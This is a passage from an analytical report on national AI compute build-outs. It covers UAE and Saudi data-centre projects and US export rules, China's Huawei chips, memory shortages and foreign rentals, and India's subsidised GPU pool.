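A US rule of July 2026 largely replaced the quota with a list of approved buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows Emirati government agencies to receive advanced chips without an export licence. It also allows this for eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI, and for two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes G42's purchases as unlimited. But the Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must become American companies or apply again.

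The approval for Emirati buyers expires and the one for American companies does not, so the old division between them still exists. There are no public figures for the chips each buyer has received, so it is impossible to check whether deliveries have ever followed the reported four-to-one split.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The company set targets of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034. That August its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said work had begun on the first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, and that both would open in early 2026. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, and the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy up to 35,000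 Blackwell Ultra chips, the same number it authorised for G42.

By autumn 2026 the visible projects were much smaller than the targets. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain was still looking for a contractor for its Al-Saad site in Riyadh, a job worth about $1 billion. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, had started on 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial zone on the Red Sea coast. Sina's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作，启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same announcement, gives 2028 as the expected opening.

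| Humain project | Planned capacity | Latest known state | Intended customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sites in Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Construction began in 2025; target opening in early 2026 | Not named |
| Data centre for xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | xAI |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October 2026 | Not named |
| Oxagon, Neom | 1.5 GW | Work on the first 100 MW began by September 2026 | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, is the first |
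| Expanded Nvidia partnership | Up to 84 MW | First chips planned for late 2026, the rest for 2027 | An unnamed US company for 50 MW |

The rows may overlap, because the chips in the last row could go into buildings counted in the others. Even if they don't, the 84 MW of chips and the first 100 MW at each of Al-Saad and Oxagon total 284 MW, 15% of the 2030 target. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the company's estimate that 84 MW corresponds to about 27,000 GPUs. If each is at least as fast as a Blackwell Ultra, together they would provide at least 68,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

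It is unclear how much computing capacity Humain had running at the end of 2026. The best-documented AI cluster in Saudi Arabia is older than the company. Groq, an American maker of inference chips, installed about 19,000 of them in Dammam in late 2024 with a subsidiary of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. That cluster can serve models to many users but cannot train frontier models. The opening date for Humain's own sites in Riyadh and Dammam has passed, but there is no published figure for the capacity in use there, so neither site is evidence of 100 MW in operation.

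Humain's financing gives a better idea of what it expects to build next. In November 2026 the company signed two loans totaling up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for about 25 megawatts of GPUs and $373 million for substations and power lines sized for up to 1 gigawatt. The GPU loan is about $12 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's standard assumption for servers and networks is $26 million per megawatt, so Humain would have to find more than half the hardware cost elsewhere.

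Nexithon Technologies reads the larger grid loan as a bet that construction will be limited more by power connections than by chips. Securing power first makes sense because a substation lasts for decades, while chips lose much of their value within a few years. But a 1-gigawatt grid connection allows construction without guaranteeing it. Nexithon Technologies also puts Aramco's stake in Humain at 49%, which would give Humain a strong backer.

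Qatar and Kuwait have smaller programmes and focus more on finance. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025. Qai announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield for projects in Qatar and abroad. In Kuwait, Microsoft agreed in 2025 to build a cloud region, a group of data centres that mainly serves nearby customers. Neither is a plan for frontier compute comparable to the Abu Dhabi campus.

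### Why the Gulf wants to build, and why American companies come

Gulf governments increasingly treat AI as central to their post-oil economies, according to Lawfare. G42's chief, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). The Saudi developer DataVolt also wants to sell computing to customers abroad, from its $1 billion data centre in Neom (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026).

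How much a host can earn depends on who owns the chips. Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of Epoch AI's standard cost for a site. If G42 owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI, it can earn a return on the whole investment, but it risks the chips becoming obsolete before it recovers their cost. If Microsoft or Oracle brings its own chips, the Emirati side earns a return only on the buildings and power supply, about a third of the investment. The reported quota assigned four-fifths of the chips to the arrangement in which US companies bring their own.

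Cheap energy is a weaker attraction than it seems. With average overheads and load, 1 MW of IT power uses about 8,300 megawatt-hours a year. If Gulf electricity were 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than American electricity, a company would save about $330,000 a year, or 6% of the yearly cost of the servers if they last five years. It would lose far more if its chips sat idle, so it cares most about getting a large power connection soon.

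Such connections are becoming harder to get in the United States. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September 2026 by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data-centre projects worldwide. Imports also met 71% of US demand for large power transformers in 2023, so new restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait for a connection.

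Many Americans also don't want data centres near them. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed AI data centres in their local area. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in the four months to the summer of 2026. Nearly 70% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed, so a developer cannot avoid the problem simply by moving to a state that favours the other party.

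So far this opposition has not sent much compute abroad. The US share of newly acquired computing power was higher in the first half of 2026 than its average since 2022. The polls asked people about their own area, and a company that fails to get a permit in one county can try another. Abu Dhabi has not been unusually fast either. Khazna took about 18 months from clearing land to finishing buildings, compared with around two years for large sites elsewhere. The Gulf could become more attractive if American permits become scarce while its own grid still has capacity for gigawatt-sized connections. War in the region makes it less attractive, because companies must now account for the cost of protecting a site and the risk of losing it.

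The projects also give the hosts diplomatic weight. American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi have a reason to care about its security and to lobby for good relations. The July 2026 rule shows some of the benefit, because it moved the Emirates into a more favoured export category for military and other sensitive goods as well as chips, though the Emirates' military cooperation with the United States also contributed to that change. According to The Straits Times, the Emirates had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology.

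### Gulf money in American AI

The same agreement committed the Emirates to investing in Stargate's data centres in the United States. MGX had been one of Stargate's first equity investors in January 2025, alongside SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. It is also a partner of BlackRock and Microsoft in an infrastructure fund, and in October 2025 the partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund has joined the partnership.

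Gulf investors also own shares in the AI developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's fund in xAI and Anthropic. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026, a few months after announcing the 500 MW data centre for it. Humain is therefore both an investor in xAI and its prospective landlord, and the Emirates has similar roles with OpenAI through MGX and G42. Holding both roles gives a developer two reasons to consider the Gulf companies' interests, but if the developer fails, they could lose both their investment and their tenant.

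Such stakes give investors little formal control over compute. A minority shareholder in a developer cannot normally decide which models it trains or where, and owning part of a data-centre company does not give an investor access to its tenants' machines. The US government can also review foreign investments for security risks and impose conditions, though AGSI reported in 2025 that the White House was working on a fast track that would likely make the process easier for Gulf sovereign wealth funds. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 was much smaller but gave it more direct influence, because its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

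Informal influence may be greater. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported purely financial investment from the Gulf in a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, before the company took Gulf money. But he warned that the prospect of money in later rounds could give such investors "soft power" and make their other requests harder to refuse. This concern applies most to companies that need new capital every year, as frontier developers do. His prediction is reasonable, and he had direct knowledge of the negotiations, but no public evidence shows a Gulf fund changing a developer's decisions about models or safety.

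Investment also helps Gulf states with the US government. In its July 2026 rule, the Commerce Department values Emirati direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion" and gives commercial ties as one reason for easier access to chips. That figure probably includes promised investment, because OpenAI's announcement mentions an Emirati commitment of $1.4 trillion, while US statistics put the direct investment already made in the tens of billions.

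The rule also provides for favourable review of licence applications that involve MGX. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, notes that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. The rule gives no specific reason for singling out MGX, and Leber and colleagues find it unclear what the United States received in return for relaxing its controls, though the sequence of events does not prove an exchange of favours.

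### How much will get built, and how much is for local users

MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (23 October 2026) judged the region's pipeline to be "still almost entirely at the design stage", even though the Gulf has the land, power and capital that developers need. MEED follows tenders and contract awards, so it is better placed to judge this than outlets that repeat announcements. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are an exception, and their 200 MW is a little over 2% of the 8.5 GW that Europe 2031 lists for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Adding the first 100 MW at Oxagon raises the share complete or under construction to 3.5%.

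Developers normally build in phases and order chips late, so a low percentage does not mean that the rest will go unbuilt. The Emirates has completed one phase and is preparing the next, which makes at least the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE likely. Saudi Arabia's Humain has made less progress toward its targets. Both countries also depend on Nvidia for most of their chips, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, warned in November that turmoil at the company could complicate their plans.

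There is no official figure for how much of the capacity local users will get. In the Emirates, the reported quota gave at most a fifth of the chips to an Emirati company, and OpenAI will probably use many of those. In Saudi Arabia, the unnamed American customer takes 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's October plan, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That leaves at most 34 MW, or 40%, for Saudi users, and other foreign customers may rent some of it. The first customer at Humain's Neom campus is Nebius, a foreign cloud company, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). On this evidence, a fifth is a reasonable guess for the local share of the large new sites, and the true figure could well be lower.

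Local people and companies can also benefit as customers of the foreign tenants. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that the completed Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Users in the Emirates would need only a small part of its capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for all purposes and more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If all 11 million or so residents of the Emirates used ChatGPT as much as the average user, their share of OpenAI's compute would be about 24,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the site's first phase and just over 1% of the full gigawatt. AI agents that work for hours at a time could raise that figure several times over and still leave most of the site for customers abroad or OpenAI's own research.

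The Emirati state has one clear way to get its own compute. Its government agencies, including the defence ministry, can now import advanced American chips without a licence, and their approval, unlike G42's, has no expiry date. The agencies would still need someone to build and run the machines, but the approval does not cover contractors or state-owned companies.

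## How is China building compute without the best foreign chips?

The Gulf states import their AI chips from American suppliers, but US export controls bar the sale of the best of those chips to China. China is the only non-Western state that tries to supply every layer itself, from memory and processors to clouds and models. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) assess each layer in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, written for the research firm Rhodium Group. They compare China with the G7 countries and their partners, and find that China leads in energy, dominates critical raw materials, and is level in AI models, while the G7 group dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

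China is still far from self-sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its AI developers use Huawei's chips, Nvidia chips imported legally or smuggled in, and a large amount of foreign capacity rented remotely.

### Huawei's processors

CSET has counted more than 180 AI chips from over 30 Chinese organisations and thinks Huawei's Ascend line is probably the most widely deployed. Huawei designs the chips and relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture them.

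Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC can print small features with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold lead to last through 2030.

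Greater reliance on SMIC has made Huawei's newest chip slower than its predecessor. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has about 76% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, and many of its dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, the 2026 flagship, Huawei shrank each of the two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The 950 is about half as fast as the four-year-old H100 and a fifth as fast as Nvidia's B300.

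SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its capacity because large dies have poor yields and phone processors were better business. SMIC could make more Ascend dies, but they would be of little use without memory to go with them.

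### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. A processor running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly to generate an answer, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

China's main memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, and breaks down Huawei's production for the year by type of memory:

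| Chip | Source of its memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a third would depend on foreign memory. Huawei sells its 950PR chip for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, because reading requires less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

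With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for an overall gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 China's factories should have cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia would get nine times as much computing per gigabyte because its chips are improving faster, so the overall gap would still be about 100 times.

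Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. This is Epoch AI's least certain figure, because output would have to grow more than tenfold in two years. That output would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but close to the total AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China could therefore fall further behind the United States and still have enough chips for very large projects.

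### More chips and more electricity

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. In any cluster, the fastest links join only a limited group of chips. Nvidia's standard group is a rack of 72, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, Huawei's chips add up to about 290, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72. Huawei's system is therefore faster, but it needs more than five times as many chips. It is also less efficient. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) calculated that it uses 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same amount of computing.

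Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. In the 384-chip version, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in tiers: 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod, and eight pods to a system. Data between distant chips crosses shared links, which may become congested. The system will work well if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published performance measurements.

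*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's boom in electricity generation as a way to narrow its AI gap with the US. More electricity does make inefficient chips easier to tolerate. But based on Epoch AI's estimate of power use in Huawei's data centres, Huawei's entire 2026 chip output would need about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, or 0.2% of China's average generation. China already has far more electricity than its chips can use, so adding power stations would not by itself give it more AI compute.

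### A worked case: Huawei's Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing speed from satellite images and public records:

1. They identified the cooling units on and around each building. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the type, size and number of units indicate how much IT power a building can support. Four buildings with dense cooling came to 286 MW. The study left out a northern zone with few cooling towers, which probably holds ordinary servers.
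2. They looked for signs of operation. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and others show coloured ghosts around the fans, which mean that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
3. They allowed for empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the directory entry for the site, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district.
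4. They filled the racks with the chips that Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened.

The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, or 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected the fourth building to open in December 2026 and raise the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

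Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Horinger also gets only about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, 38% of the rate Epoch AI projects for the first phase of Stargate UAE. Chinese electricity would have to be about 60% cheaper than Emirati electricity for Horinger to match Stargate UAE's power cost per unit of computing.

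Horinger's next building, which Epoch AI expects in February 2028, would widen this difference. Because it would use Ascend 950s, it would provide about 40% less computing per megawatt than the existing buildings, adding 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. In Abu Dhabi, newer chips should increase computing per megawatt.

Huawei has not built unusually fast either. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, the first AI building opened in June 2025, and the site took almost three years to reach 170 MW. China Daily's *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) gave a planned capacity of over a million servers. The AI buildings now running hold about 113,000 chips, and a server usually contains several, so these buildings account for only a small fraction of that capacity.

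Horinger is still large enough for serious training. At a third of its peak speed, it would need about three weeks to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But Chinese developers have few sites of this size, and they must share them among many users and experiments.

A much larger site could have escaped notice, but the number of chips in existence would limit its size. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Together, they would have about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, is also in Inner Mongolia and may be for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI estimates that it has 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation and projects 388,000 for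 the third quarter of 2027.

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek is planning another large site nearby. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that the site would be roughly one gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for it, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. These chips would provide only about 80,000 H100-equivalents, 4% of what Epoch AI projects for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. At the rate of power use projected for Horinger's next building, they would use less than a third of the DeepSeek site's gigawatt.

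### What the state does

In 2021 the Chinese government adopted a strategy called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which moves data centres from the crowded east coast to western regions with cheap land and electricity. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, belongs to one of the strategy's eight national hubs. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that data centres must also get 80% of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade, a requirement that favours regions with large wind and solar farms. The $27 billion in the title covers signed projects, not operating ones.

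Electricity prices matter greatly to these sites' operators. China Mobile's AI data centre in Hohhot, near Horinger, spent about 290 million yuan (roughly $40 million) on electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses. Operating expenses normally exclude chip purchases, so electricity is a smaller share of the full cost. Local governments also use power prices to promote domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. A discount of that size would offset most of the cost of the extra power those chips need.

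The central government also subsidises chipmaking. A state semiconductor fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* covers a 2025 report of three new chip factories linked to Huawei and an expansion at SMIC.

Officials also press Chinese buyers to use domestic chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress shows how China is rebuilding an AI* describes increasing orders to do so. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects. Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where export licences existed.

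This pressure gives Huawei customers who find and help fix its faults, but it leaves Chinese developers with much less computing power in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and has better memory, so that shipment would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. Refusing such chips makes sense only if China's government expects the United States to cut off supplies again.

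Hart reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. An exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the target equals about 10 million H100s. China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's projected production with Chinese memory would bring the total to under 5 million by the end of 2028. Other Chinese chipmakers would add some capacity, but to reach the target, the ministry would probably still need either millions of foreign chips or Chinese memory production to grow as much as optimistic projections suggest.

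### Idle and hard-to-use capacity

There is little recent evidence on idle capacity. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused, after local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build. The 76% occupancy rate around Horinger is newer and much better, but it covers only one favoured district and counts racks with servers in them, whether or not the servers are busy. China can have idle capacity and a shortage of compute at the same time, because small, scattered sites are little use for large training runs.

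Weak software makes even good data centers harder to use. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, have been used and corrected for many more years than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

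Chinese developers have made progress since then, but how much is unclear. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, to Huawei's systems. But Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, whose training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips. At least 40% of leading models came with no indication of the hardware used, so other laboratories may use Ascend chips without disclosing it.

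Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model is writing answers. This may be why DeepSeek, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*, plans to run models on its new Huawei chips but has no current plan to train on them.

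### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Many Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres to train models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, puts this remote capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about half of all compute capacity in China at the end of 2025, and more than Huawei's output for the year. The forecast came out in October, before a US rule of 19 November 2026 required licences for large rentals of this kind.

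Large companies, like start-ups, rent computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a New York Times finding that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was approaching specialist cloud companies in Europe for access to Nvidia chips, Hess (2026) reported in early November in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week the US announced the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-October market price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year, or 5,500 H100-equivalents.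 A long contract would probably be cheaper, so the same money would rent more chips.

Moonshot may also have rented banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a contract for 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. With the usual eight chips per server, they would add only about 640 H100-equivalents.

On 26 November The Business Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. If development time depends mainly on compute, this doubling would mean that at least half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. The sources were describing a worst case, and Moonshot could find other suppliers or spend longer on each model for other reasons. But the estimate is consistent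 with the company's search for chips on two continents.

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has also fallen behind schedule. Its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, was due in November 2026, but one of the same report's sources said the new restrictions could push it into 2027. The source partly blamed better American defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Lost compute therefore explains only part of the delay. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to speed up development of its own chips.

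### Can China supply other states?

Chinese companies already sell cloud services in many countries. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023 and one in Cairo in 2024, and Alibaba has data centres in Dubai and across Southeast Asia. These sites mostly provide ordinary computing and storage, and may not contain many AI chips.

China seems to export very few AI chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand older Ascend 910B chips in the low thousands, but had not completed a deal. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. There is no published total for Chinese AI chip exports.

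Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that these models can run abroad on American chips and clouds. A government can therefore adopt a Chinese open-weight model without buying anything from Huawei, but it would still depend on American companies for the hardware.

Huawei could probably equip a foreign ministry or university with a few thousand chips for inference. It could not supply a project like Stargate UAE without leaving its customers at home with fewer chips, since the first phase would take about 29% of its 2026 output. Large imports of Nvidia chips would ease this trade-off, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that H200 sales could enable China to build competing data centres around the world. Without such imports, large exports probably won't be possible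 until about 2030. If Huawei's production then reaches the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic case, a tenth of one year's output would nearly match the full gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE.

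## What are India, Southeast Asia, Brazil and other states building?

Few governments outside the Gulf and China can pay for a gigawatt campus or rely on a domestic chip industry. India, Malaysia, Brazil, Kazakhstan and others depend on American chips, mostly Nvidia's, and their policies differ mainly in what the state contributes. India subsidises time on a shared pool of chips. Malaysia offers foreign companies land and power near Singapore, Brazil has tried cutting taxes on equipment, and Kazakhstan has bought a small cluster.

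### India's public pool of chips

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The largest share, 44%, is for compute. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, and by March 2026 the mission had "onboarded" 38,231, according to a minister's statement to parliament reported by IANS (2026).

Cloud companies bid to supply GPU time, approved users rent it from them, and the government pays part of the bill rather than buying the chips itself. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services among 14 suppliers. In the first round, ten companies committed 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s.

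"Onboarded" means that a supplier has committed a GPU to the scheme. The supplier may still have to install it, and users occupy far fewer:

| Stage | GPUs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the first two rounds | 34,333 | Mid-2025 |
| Installed | About 17,300 | June 2025 |
| Onboarded | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | Probably early 2026 |
| In use | 7,418 | Probably early 2026 |

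The installation figure comes from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The last two rows come from a letter to suppliers that the Economic Times reported and veda.ng, an unsigned website, summarises. In March 2026, telecomlive.in's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* also put use at a fifth of the available chips. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a Bengaluru research centre, found a much higher number on the mission's own portal in a study supported by Amazon Web Services, with 22,754 GPUs allocated by November 2025. The portal may count a GPU again each time it goes to a new user.

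Users pay little. The lowest bid for an H100 in May 2025 was 153 rupees an hour. After the standard subsidy of up to 40%, a user pays as little as 92 rupees (about $1.06), which matches the user price in The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The government usually advertises 65 rupees. Since the average bid was about 115 rupees, this is more likely the average for the whole pool after the full subsidy than the price of entry-level chips, as veda.ng describes it. A user who wants an H100, or who gets less than the full subsidy, pays more.

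Established researchers can get small, unsubsidised allocations automatically. A committee reviews larger requests and every request for a subsidy. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies had 78, more than any other group. By August, 237 projects had 9.3 million GPU-hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is less than 3% of the roughly 335 million GPU-hours the whole pool could supply in a year.

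That total almost certainly leaves out the largest users. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the figure for all 237 projects. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) finds that over 85% of the compute subsidy, which it puts at more than 1,100 crore rupees, went to companies and consortia building Indian models. The paper describes this money as disbursed, but most of it must have been only approved, because the mission had received just 401 crore rupees for all purposes by 9 February 2026.

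Developers have used the pool to build several models. Sarvam trained models of 30 and 105 billion parameters and released their weights. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, built Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and, according to Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission*, supports 22 Indian languages. Gnani.AI has launched a speech-to-speech model. Sarvam was allocated 4,096 H100s. At a third of peak speed, these would perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months, which is about eleven times the compute used to train Falcon 180B and 40% of the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. However, Sarvam could not use all of that compute for a single training run.

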